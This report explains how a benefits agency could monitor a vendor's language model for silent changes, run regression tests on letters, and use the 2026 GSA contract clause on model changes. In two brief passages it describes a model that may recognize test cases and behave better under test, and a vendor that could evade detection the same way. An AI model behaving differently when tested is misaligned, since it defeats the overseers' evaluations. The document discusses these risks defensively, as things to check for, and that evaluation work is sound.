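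A threshold that low also requires more data. With 10 records in each period, there are 184,756 ways to split the pool of 20, and swapping the two groups gives the same S. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2 / 184,756, or about 0.0011%. This is above the corrected hourly threshold, so the test could never raise an alarm, however drastically the vendor changed the model. With 24 records in each period, there are more than enough splits, but the customer needs at least 175,000 shuffles to measure a probability that small.

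For a benefits agency, the daily schedule is the better choice. The agency can still collect one response an hour, but it runs the test once a day, with a less extreme threshold. This can delay detection by up to a day. An agency that monitors ten services should also divide the threshold by ten.

Another solution is to accumulate evidence over several tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values, scores whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. A score of 20 or more will therefore occur by chance at most one time in 20, and the customer can keep checking without correcting for each look. In the paper's trials, an hourly monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and coarser rounding at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

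### Harmless alarms and missed changes

An alarm does not show what changed or whether the letters are worse. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier, so the model may have been exactly the same. On DeepInfra, another provider, almost every check of one model triggered an alarm during November 2025, while the same model was completely stable on its developer's own service. An agency with such an erratic provider would learn little from each alarm, though it might reasonably look for another provider.

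The vendor may not be responsible for the change. Many contractors send requests through a gateway, software that passes them to one of several model providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) describes a gateway that sent requests to a different provider after an error and still reported success. If the benefits agency's contractor used such a gateway, the agency could blame the vendor for a change made by the contractor's software.

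The tests also miss some changes. If a vendor shortened answers by changing only the point at which the model stops, the first token would stay the same. Sending the letter "x" as a prompt won't reveal a new document in a search index or a stricter filter for sensitive topics. A fault that misroutes a small share of requests, like Anthropic's in August 2025, would barely change an average over 24 requests. A test that calls the model directly can't detect a new system prompt in the vendor's chat product, so an agency whose staff use that product has to test through it.

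The biggest practical obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them when Chauvin and colleagues asked. OpenAI's API rejects such requests for many of its newer models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which are models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

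Testing with border inputs is also hard on recent models. It needs a temperature near zero, but Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. It also needs to get the first token cheaply, which is difficult if the model always reasons first. Customers cannot switch reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and the lowest reasoning setting listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is "low". The two cheapest methods therefore work best on older and open-weight models. For the newest closed models, an agency will probably have to compare whole answers, which costs more but needs no special settings.

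A vendor that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside testing can reveal unintended changes but cannot prove a model's identity when the vendor is trying to deceive the customer. Attestation is a stronger method, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a code for the exact configuration that produced it. The vendor has to build this, and it would be expensive at commercial scale. An agency can make evasion harder at little cost by mixing invented case files into its normal traffic.

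Contract terms can also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, though only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five prohibit certain competing uses in language that could extend to benchmarking. A benefits office is not really a competitor, but it should get written permission to test before it depends on the results.

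### Using an alarm to trigger a retest

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that "detection alone is not governance", because the customer still has to decide which changes matter. An alarm is too weak to justify suspending an authorization, but it does justify rerunning the agency's own tests on benefits letters, which can show whether the change did any harm.

Abraham and Bucknall propose something similar for regulation. A measurable drift in behavior would require a vendor to update its documentation, while a large shift in ability or in what the model refuses to do would require a full new evaluation. They also want vendors to log every change to prompts, filters and routing, whether or not anyone can detect an effect. These logs would cover many of the changes that outside tests miss, but they depend on the vendor's cooperation, whereas an agency can start its own monitoring immediately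 if the terms of service allow it.

The main benefit of a daily test would be catching changes sooner. Under FedRAMP's rules, the benefits agency could send about 2,000 letters before it received notice of a new model. If a daily test caught the change at the next check, that number would fall to about 200, plus any letters sent during the retest. The work would be manageable, since at the rate in the 189-endpoint study the agency would retest about once a year. The agency could also compare its alarms with the vendor's notices, and an alarm with no matching notice would give the authorizing official a specific date to ask about.

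The agency should compare new outputs with a sample from the day of approval. The 189-endpoint study compared each day with the day before, which works well for sudden changes. But if a vendor moves customers to a new model gradually over six weeks, no single day may look unusual. Comparison with the approval-day sample would reveal the accumulated difference. Over many months it might also detect trivial differences, so the agency should set a minimum size for S as well as a p-value. Once the official has accepted the changed service, its outputs become the new reference.

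Because the tests miss some changes, a year without alarms doesn't prove that the service is unchanged. An agency still needs to retest on a fixed schedule and whenever the vendor announces a new model. It also needs to name someone to receive the alarms, because an automated warning is as easy to ignore as a provider's monthly report.

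## A regression test for a benefits assistant

After an alarm or a vendor's notice, the agency needs a behavioral regression test to find out whether the letters have gotten worse. Staff run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for what the new one does worse. A case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip.

A higher average score can hide many negative flips. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested old and new versions of two small open-weight models on the same 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Both new versions scored higher overall, Llama by 1.6 points and Qwen by 2.8. But the new Llama was worse at physics, and the new Qwen was worse at law, which is more relevant to a benefits agency. The Qwen result is less certain because chance alone could have produced as many worsened questions as Cacioli counted.

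It is also hard to predict which cases will flip, so an agency has to run the cases to find its negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal, such as low confidence, that would predict which answers an update would break. No signal worked best for every task and pair of versions, and computing the signals requires access to a model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't give. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

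### What recent work proposes

*Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026) proposes that customers write a "production contract" that states what the model must do, group their test prompts by risk, and block an update if any group falls below its threshold. In its example of an assistant that writes software, more than 95% of the database code must pass the tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no code may contain a security violation. The benefits agency's contract might require every denial letter to state the correct appeal deadline.

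*Test Before You Deploy* reports a manual trial of the idea on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login code held up well across versions, but structured output did not. One model answered in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped its answer in extra data. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change, but randomness could explain it just as well, because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition and left open how many runs are enough.

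*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers similar ground for products such as clinical research systems. It sorts risks into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and misuse. A company keeps a fixed set of test cases and reruns it whenever the model, the prompts or the search ranking changes, or after a major update to the documents. Zhou would let the company run only part of the set after a minor prompt edit. That saves work, but Anthropic's 100-word limit was also a minor prompt edit, and Anthropic found the harm only with a wider set of tests. Zhou illustrates the framework with one assistant, sets no pass marks and has not tried it across organizations.

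In November, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, proposed a simple drift statistic, D. It is the probability that two versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version]

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the new assistant refuses to draft 12 of the 1,000 letters the old one drafted, and nothing else changes, D is 1.2%. If it drafts all 1,000 but leaves out the appeal deadlines, D is zero. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D misses such omissions and recommend scoring correctness as well. They also note that a nonzero D is not a failure, because the new outcome may be better. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment.

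The evidence that such tests protect anyone consists of a manual trial with 25 prompts, one illustrated framework and an untried formula. None involved letters to the public. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The statistical methods are much better established, and an agency can apply them to its own cases now.

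### Choosing the cases

This test for the benefits agency is hypothetical, and its results are invented. Staff assemble 1,000 case files, 100 in each of ten categories, such as missing documents, payment amounts, scanned pay slips and appeal deadlines. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) explains why groups of related cases are the right unit to compare. One wrong answer may be chance, and an overall score doesn't show which kind of work got worse.

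The cases come from three places:

| Source | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, with names and numbers replaced | A claimant has sent one of three required pay slips | The letter asks for the two missing slips and nothing else |
| Past failures | A denial letter that once went out without its deadline | The letter gives the right date and explains how to appeal |
| Prohibited outputs | A claimant's brother asks how much she receives | The assistant does not reveal the amount |

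Staff should choose the test cases first and then run the old version on them again, even if it has failed some of them before. Suppose the assistant gets a case right half the time, and staff add that case because the assistant once failed it. If they count that failure as the old version's result, a new version that is no better has an even chance of appearing to fix the problem.

Test cases can also leak. If the vendor trains the new model on its customers' requests, or on cases someone has posted online, the model may learn the answers and look better than it is. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see (NIST, 2026). Outside experts can contribute datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency could offer some invented benefits cases, though the program would probably test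 only the model, without the assistant's prompts and documents. A simpler precaution is to hold back a few hundred cases and use them only when a decision depends on the result.

The opposite problem is that test cases go out of date. If Congress shortens the appeal period, the old answer key is wrong, and a version that has learned the new rule will have its correct answers marked wrong. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The agency could replace the cases affected by a new rule and add 100 recent ones each quarter, as long as it runs both versions on every new case.

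### Fixing the scoring and the margin

Staff write the scoring rules before they see any of the new version's letters. Otherwise, someone who likes the new model may accept "contact us soon if you disagree" in place of a deadline. A letter passes only if it contains every required fact.

Many testers use another AI model to grade the assistant's letters, and that grader can change too. Suppose it accepted "within two months" in the spring but accepts only an exact date by the autumn. If the agency compares spring grades with autumn grades, the assistant will appear to have gotten worse when only the grader has changed. The agency should therefore save the letters as well as the grades. When the new letters arrive, it can mix them with the old ones, remove the labels, and have one grader score them all in the same session.

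The agency can check deadlines without an AI grader, because the case file contains the right date and ordinary software can look for it in the letter. The software may mark a correct letter wrong if the new version writes "60 days from the date of this notice" where the old one wrote "March 14", so a person should read the letters whose results changed between versions before anyone acts on the number of changes.

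The approver also sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance to tolerate. In a non-inferiority test, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it, the tester assumes that the new model is worse by more than this margin and needs data strong enough to reject that assumption. Simply finding no difference between the two versions is weak evidence, because a test with 20 cases would find no difference between most pairs of models.

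The method comes from drug trials. The US guidance on it is FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), and the European Medicines Agency published a draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* in late 2025. Under the draft, a drug company must justify its margin and fix it before the trial, and it can't justify a wider margin by expecting the new drug to have other advantages. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency shouldn't accept more bad letters because the new model is cheaper. The draft also warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, as a test full of easy cases would for two models.

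There is no standard margin for language models. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 programming tasks. If the benefits agency chose 2 points and sent 200 letters a day, the margin would permit up to four more faulty letters every business day, or about 1,000 a year. The official should see the margin as a number of faulty letters before agreeing to it.

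### Running the old version twice

Staff run the old version twice to learn how many results change without an update. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran one small Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions, with the same command and randomness switched off. The second run scored almost the same, but 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different chips or serving software raised that to as much as 2.8%. For this reason, the researchers reject using a fixed limit on such changes as a sign that a model has got worse.

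The variation can be far larger on hard questions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems it was supposed to reject. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

In the hypothetical test, the old version gets 940 cases right in its first run and 939 in its second. Six cases go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so 1.1% of the results change without an update. Among the 100 appeal-deadline cases, one changes in each direction and the score is 95 both times.

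The best time for both runs is the day of approval, while the old version is certain to be available. A small office can start with these two runs and a spreadsheet. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) shows how to go further by separating several sources of variation and estimating each case's difficulty.

### The overall result

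The agency now runs the new version on the same 1,000 cases and compares the results with the old version's first run, case by case:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 910 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 35 | 25 |

Both versions got 910 cases right. The old version also got 30 right that the new one got wrong (negative flips), and the new version got 35 right that the old one got wrong (gains), for totals of 940 and 945. Sheng and Lu calculate the negative flip rate only over cases the old version got right, which here gives 30 / 940, or 3.2%.

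McNemar's test, published in 1947, asks whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 935 cases on which the versions agree, because they can't show which version is better. If the two are equally good, each of the 65 remaining cases is as likely to favor one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

(30 − 35)² / (30 + 35) = 25 / 65 ≈ 0.38

If the versions were equally good, a value at least this large would turn up more than half the time (p ≈ 0.54). An exact binomial calculation gives p ≈ 0.62. Neither calculation shows an overall difference.

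The non-inferiority test takes three steps:

1. The gain is (35 − 30) / 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points.
2. Its standard error is √[(30 + 35) − (35 − 30)² / 1,000] / 1,000, or about 0.81 points.
3. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.81, or about −0.8 points.

The data are therefore compatible with a small loss but hardly with one as large as 2 points, so the new version passes. It would also pass with the stricter bound that the EMA uses for drugs, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and gives about −1.1 points.

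Testing both versions on the same cases makes the result more precise. If the agency had given each version its own 1,000 cases, the standard error would have been about 1.04 points, and it would have needed two-thirds more cases to reach the same precision. Kübler and colleagues found that comparing results case by case could detect a real loss of 0.3 points across about 20,000 questions.

If the agency stopped here, it would approve the new version.

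### The appeal deadlines

The results by category look very different:

| Cases | Old version right | New version right | Negative flips | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal deadlines (100) | 95 | 72 | 25 | 2 |
| Nine other categories (900) | 845 | 873 | 5 | 33 |
| All (1,000) | 940 | 945 | 30 | 35 |

The new version is better at most of the work. Outside the deadline cases, it raised the share of correct letters from 93.9% to 97.0%, and its five negative flips there were no more than the old version produced when compared with itself. But it got 25 of the 95 deadline letters wrong that the old version had gotten right, and the gains elsewhere hid these errors.

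With only 27 disagreements, the agency should count exactly. If the versions were equally good, the chance of two or fewer gains in 27 tosses would be:

(1 + 27 + 351) / 2²⁷ = 379 / 134,217,728 ≈ 0.0000028

The three terms in the numerator are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two gains. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided outcome in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.000006.

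The agency tested ten categories, however, and with a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Holm correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, keeps that chance at or below 5%. The agency ranks the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The p-value for the deadline category is about 900 times smaller than its threshold of 0.005, so the agency can't dismiss the result as a false alarm from testing ten categories.

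*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that correcting for multiple comparisons means it takes more cases to detect the same harm. With ten categories, and no gains in the affected one, it takes nine negative flips for the p-value to fall below 0.005. The new version could have broken eight deadline letters, taking the score from 95 to 87, without triggering the corrected test. For work where that would be intolerable, the agency should give the category its own limit and have someone read every flip, rather than rely on a significance test.

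A separate margin for each category is a good idea, but 100 cases are too few for a tight margin. If the versions disagreed on only four deadline cases, two in each direction, their scores would be equal, but the lower bound on the difference would be −3.3 points and the update would fail a 2-point margin. The agency can either write more deadline cases or accept a wider margin for that category and rely on people to review the cases where the versions disagree.

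The 1,000-case total is also misleading because it doesn't weight tasks by how often they come up in real letters. Deadlines make up a tenth of the test, but suppose 40% of the agency's letters must contain one. Weighted that way, the old version's accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 93.9%, or about 94%. The new version's is 0.4 × 72% + 0.6 × 97%, or 87%. Accuracy on real letters would therefore fall by seven points, even though the test score rose by half a point. Letters with a wrong or missing deadline would rise from about 4 a day to 22.

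D does not help here. If both versions drafted a letter in every case, D would be zero. If the agency counted "correct letter" and "faulty letter" as the two outcomes, D would be 6.5%, but more than half of that drift would be improvement.

Single runs also leave some uncertainty about individual letters. For Llama, Cacioli found that comparing one run of each version missed 42% of the questions on which the model's success rate had really shifted, and that a quarter of the flips it did detect were noise. Three runs per question gave fairly reliable results. Before deciding what went wrong, the benefits agency could run the deadline cases twice more on each version, which would take 400 drafts.

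### Failures too rare for the test

Some failures are serious enough that even one in a thousand matters. The assistant could pass all 100 prohibited-output cases and still occasionally tell a relative about a claimant's payments. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The agency can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%.

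If the assistant's failure rate were 1%, it would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero failures in 300 trials therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, in 50,000 letters |
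|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The trials have to be independent and resemble real requests. Running 30 cases ten times each gives 300 results but not 300 independent trials, because a model that handles a case well once will usually do so again. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Few offices will write 3,000 test cases for every serious failure they can imagine. It is usually easier to make the failure impossible by other means. For example, if ordinary software stops the assistant from opening any file except the claimant's own, the agency doesn't have to estimate how often the model would reveal someone else's payments.

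A clean result is also reliable only if the model behaves at work as it does in a test, and a model may recognize a test. It could do so easily if a hundred claimants were all named Jane Doe and born on January 1. The agency can use realistic names and dates and send test cases through the same channel as its daily work. It can also write some cases in two forms, one obviously artificial and one lifelike, and check whether the model does better on the artificial ones. The best check is to read a random sample of real letters each month. If 5% of deadlines are wrong in the test but 20% are wrong in the real letters, the agency should rely on the 20% figure.

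### Agents and long tasks

A letter is easier to score than the work of an agent, which might open a case file, look up a rule, calculate a payment, update the record and then write to the claimant. NAAIMES (2026), the international network's document on good evaluation practice, does not cover tests of agents. It notes that these tests raise further problems, such as how reliable the agent is from run to run and how testers set up the software and the isolated environment around it.

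Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that an agent may reach the right answer by a wrong path and then fail when circumstances change. For example, the benefits agent might get the deadline in a letter right by guessing from a similar case, without opening the rule. It would then pass the test until the rule changed.

The agency can still score parts of a long task. Software can check whether the agent opened the right file, consulted the current rule, left other records alone and saved the correct payment. Changing the wrong claimant's record should count as a failure even if the letter is perfect. A person has to judge what these checks won't cover, such as whether the agent should have stopped and asked a caseworker.

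Because each task takes longer, the agency will probably have fewer of them, so its bounds will be looser. To make good use of a small testing budget, Muse and colleagues run a few examples from each group on the new version, use the agent's logs to estimate which groups have probably got worse, and test those groups first. This found worsened groups sooner than testing in random order. But their agents repaired software, where automated tests can usually show whether a repair works, and there is no ready-made equivalent for benefits decisions.

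An agency that lacks the cases and staff to test an agent properly can give the agent less to do. It can let the agent prepare a change to a record but require a caseworker to approve it, which turns a long task back into one a person can check.

### What the test costs

Two runs of the old version and one of the new produce 3,000 letters, which would take 250 hours to read at five minutes each. If software does the first scoring, staff can read only the 65 cases that flipped, which is 130 letters, or about 11 hours. They should also read a random sample of perhaps 100 letters that the software scored as correct for both versions, in case it is missing an error that both make. The total is then under 20 hours for each update. Writing the cases and the answer key beforehand is more work, and it takes people who know the benefits rules.

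The agency could save money with fewer cases, but not many fewer. If the versions are equally good and disagree on 6.5% of cases, an 80% chance of passing a 2-point margin requires:

0.065 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,000 cases

With half as many, a harmless update would fail much more often, and investigating the failures would use up the savings. A tester can sometimes stop early when the answer is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulated a team that wants a new model to beat the old one by at least 2 points, and found that the team needed 63% of the examples on average. The stopping rule has to be part of the plan, because a tester who stops whenever the numbers look good will approve too many bad updates.

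Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that never flip. They ran a model ten times with a little added randomness on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing those cases shortened the test by almost half, and it still caught 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that one compressed version of the model produced. This works well for compressed copies of a single model but could be a serious mistake for a new model. The method might have removed the benefits agency's deadline letters, because the old version got nearly all of them right.

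### Accept, restrict, roll back or reauthorize

The authorizing official should approve the decision rule along with the test, before either version runs.

| Decision | When to take it |
|---|---|
| Accept | The new version passes the overall margin and the limit for each critical category, and staff confirm no prohibited output |
| Restrict | It fails only at tasks that staff can take away from it or check every time |
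| Roll back | It fails at tasks the agency can't separate from the rest, or a restriction will take time to set up, and the old version is still available and secure |
| Reauthorize | Neither a restriction nor the old version would bring the risk back to what the official accepted, or the new version can do things that the approval never covered |

An inconclusive result does not justify accepting the new model. If the lower bound falls below the margin but no category is clearly worse, the agency should run the cases it held back and combine the two sets using a rule it wrote beforehand. The official can still reject a model that passes. Similarly, EMA says that a drug that meets the margin does not automatically receive a favorable decision.

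In the hypothetical test, the official should roll back at once if the old version is still available, because otherwise 18 more claimants a day would get a letter with a wrong or missing deadline. The agency can then have ordinary software copy the deadline from the case file into every letter that needs one. After that, it could adopt the new version and benefit from its better performance in the other nine categories, under a written restriction that the model does not supply deadlines.

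The agency could instead add "always state the appeal deadline" to the system prompt. This may well work, but it is another change to the system, and a longer prompt could affect the payment letters. The agency would have to rerun all 1,000 cases. It would also need new deadline cases, because staff will have adjusted the prompt's wording until the old ones passed.

If the vendor has already shut down the old version, the agency can go back to templates for letters that carry appeal rights while it builds the fix. If it can't, perhaps because it no longer has the staff, the system needs reauthorization, and the official has to decide openly whether to accept one that gets more than a quarter of its deadlines wrong. The federal trigger for reauthorization depends on security and privacy risk, so a failed letter test may not force that decision by itself. To cover this case, the official can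 make passing the test a condition of the original authorization.

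## The 2026 GSA contract clause on model changes

An official can allow use of the assistant only if it passes a test, but the agency needs a contract to make the vendor keep the old version running while staff test the new one. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote such terms into GSAR 552.239-7001, a standard clause for AI purchases in its acquisition regulation.

### Which purchases the clause covers

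GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. Many are part of the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial products and services. GSA also negotiates "OneGov" deals, which give the whole government discounts. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in October 2026 GSA expanded its OneGov deal for Anthropic's Claude with a 40% discount on usage. GSA also signed a deal with US AI, a small business, to offer agencies pilot projects for $1, according to the same report.

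The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The language model must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into or come out of it. The benefits assistant meets both conditions. A consultant who uses a chatbot privately to draft a report for the agency is normally exempt.

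The regulation governs GSA's contracts, so an agency that buys its assistant under its own contract would have to copy the terms into that contract. The clause may also not cover products that gain AI later. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, asked what happens when a vendor adds a language model to a product the government has already bought. For example, a case-management system could gain a letter-drafting feature under a contract signed before the clause existed.

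### From the March draft to the October version

GSA released the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, and planned to add it to the Schedule in that spring's update. It then extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of the update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The revised draft of June 17, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), covered only large language models. It drew more than 75 comments over the summer.

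GSA then adopted the clause as a class deviation, which departs from the published regulation for a whole class of contracts. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to put it into the Schedule on November 6. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that a deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has set no dates. Contracting officers, who sign and manage government purchases, may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to.

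The table compares the terms that matter most when a model changes. The March terms come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June terms come from passages quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) and in other comments. The October terms come from Will's report and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post on what private buyers could adopt from the clause.

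| Term | March draft | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a successor before the old model goes | Reasonable effort; 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts; 30 and 15 days, with an exception when another company controls the retirement |
| Advance notice of planned changes | 30 days, for changes in the AI systems disclosed or the companies providing them | 30 days, for any planned material change, including a new model | Neither Will nor Zava mentions one |
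| Notice that a change has made the service worse | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it |
| Government's own automated tests | At any time; contractor must supply tools | Contractor must supply tools | Contractor must make best efforts to supply tools |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

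All periods are in calendar days. The seven-day notice covers changes that increase bias, weaken guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrade performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the contractor found.

### Hypothetical: an announced successor

Suppose the benefits agency's vendor makes its own model and plans to replace Version 4 with Version 5. The vendor gives the agency access to Version 5 on Monday, February 1, 2027. If Version 5 is a major version, the agency should have both models through March 2, or 21 working days.

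That is enough time for the regression test. Staff who have already written their test cases could run them in the first week and find the missing appeal deadlines. They could then have software insert the deadlines and rerun all 1,000 cases while Version 4 still works. The successor-access term helps the agency because FedRAMP's rules alone would let the vendor announce the same change two weeks after finishing it.

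A minor version would leave the agency only ten working days, enough for one test but probably not for a repair and a retest. The March draft defined neither "major" nor "minor", and version numbers don't reliably show how much has changed. OpenAI's step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 looks minor but brought three new models. A vendor that retrained a model and kept its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, might argue that it had not replaced the model.

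The vendor also promises only reasonable efforts, which Zava does not read as a guarantee of access. A vendor short of computing capacity could argue that running both versions for a month was unreasonable. Zava advises buyers to agree with the vendor, before signing, on when the evaluation period starts and where their staff can access the new model.

The agency gets time to test Version 5 but can't veto the change. Even if Version 5 fails, the vendor can shut down Version 4 on March 3. The agency would at least have its test results by then, which it could use to ask for an extension or prepare templates for the letters that Version 5 gets wrong.

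### Hypothetical: an unannounced prompt edit

Now suppose the vendor keeps Version 4 but adds a line to its system prompt on Monday, March 1, 2027, asking for shorter answers. The vendor's tests show no loss of quality, but they contain no benefits letters. The assistant starts to leave out appeal deadlines, and 18 more claimants a day receive a faulty letter, as in the regression test.

The vendor has not replaced a model, so it does not have to provide access to a successor. It also does not have to give the seven-day notice, because the seven days start when the contractor *identifies* a harmful change, and this vendor believes its edit was harmless. It can therefore comply with both terms without disclosing the edit.

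A claimant's lawyer complains on Monday, May 10. By then the agency has sent letters on 50 business days, and about 900 more claimants than usual have received a faulty one. If the vendor traces the problem to its prompt on Friday, May 14, its notice is due on May 21. The notice would explain the cause of harm that the agency had already reported to the vendor.

Under the June draft, agencies might have learned of the edit in advance. The draft required 30 days' notice of any planned material change, which it defined to include "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness" of the service. An edit to a prompt fits that description. An agency that wants such notice should check whether its contract requires it.

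Two of Anthropic's past problems show how much a vendor's duty to give notice under this clause depends on what it knows. When the company lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, its tests had already shown slightly worse results. Under this clause, it would have owed a notice if the change was material. The routing error of 2025 lasted from August 5 to September 4. If Anthropic had identified the harm only on the last day, it could have met the deadline with a notice sent on September 11, 37 days after the error began.

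The vendor also judges whether a change is material. The June draft required notice of "any change" with the listed effects, but the October version covers a "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other effects. How much this narrows the duty depends on how "material" is defined. Under the broad June definition, almost any edit is material, but software companies asked GSA to tighten it. Either way, a vendor with thousands of customers may see an omitted deadline in one agency's letters as a small loss.

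An agency can reduce this uncertainty by defining "material" in its own order. For example, it could count a change as material if more than 2 in 100 test letters lose a required fact. The March draft expressly let the parties to an order add to its terms on model changes. The agency would still have to check the letters for lost facts itself, since the vendor doesn't run the agency's cases.

### The right to test the service

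The clause lets an agency run its own automated tests, which are a better way to find such harm than waiting for a notice. The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", a phrase broad enough to include appeal deadlines.

The agency may test the system as deployed and configured for its users, with the vendor's instructions and filters in place, so its tests can catch an edit to the prompt. If the agency had run its 100 deadline cases through the assistant itself every Monday morning, it would have seen the drop on March 8, after about 90 additional faulty letters instead of 900.

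Many AI companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Wiley reports that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms, including click-through terms. This largely removes the obstacle when the agency's contractor is the model maker. A reseller may still be bound by the same restriction if it accepted it in a separate agreement with the model maker that GSA did not sign.

An agency may have the right to test a model but no working connection for doing so. The March draft required contractors to supply tools for automated testing, while the October version calls for only their best efforts. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that many contractors cannot currently provide such tools. Zava sensibly suggests trying out the testing connection during the pilot, when a buyer can still withdraw.

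For agents, the clause also requires the contractor to provide a summary of the agent's recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. This summary could help explain a failed test. It only has to cover what the system records, and it might show a switch to another model but probably not a rewritten prompt.

After a failed test, the agency can stop using the assistant. The March and June drafts tied suspension to performance problems, but the October version lets the government suspend use "at any time". An agency no longer has to show that missing deadlines are a performance problem before it acts. However, suspension does not restore the old prompt, and the agency still needs another way to send its letters.

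If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of shutting the service down, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the cap is $100,000. This potential charge gives the vendor some reason to cooperate, although the agency would first need grounds to terminate.

### When a reseller supplies the assistant

Many contractors sell products built on another company's model. If that company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only notify the agency within five business days of receiving the company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor model as soon as it is available. In that case, the 30- and 15-day periods may be impossible to meet.

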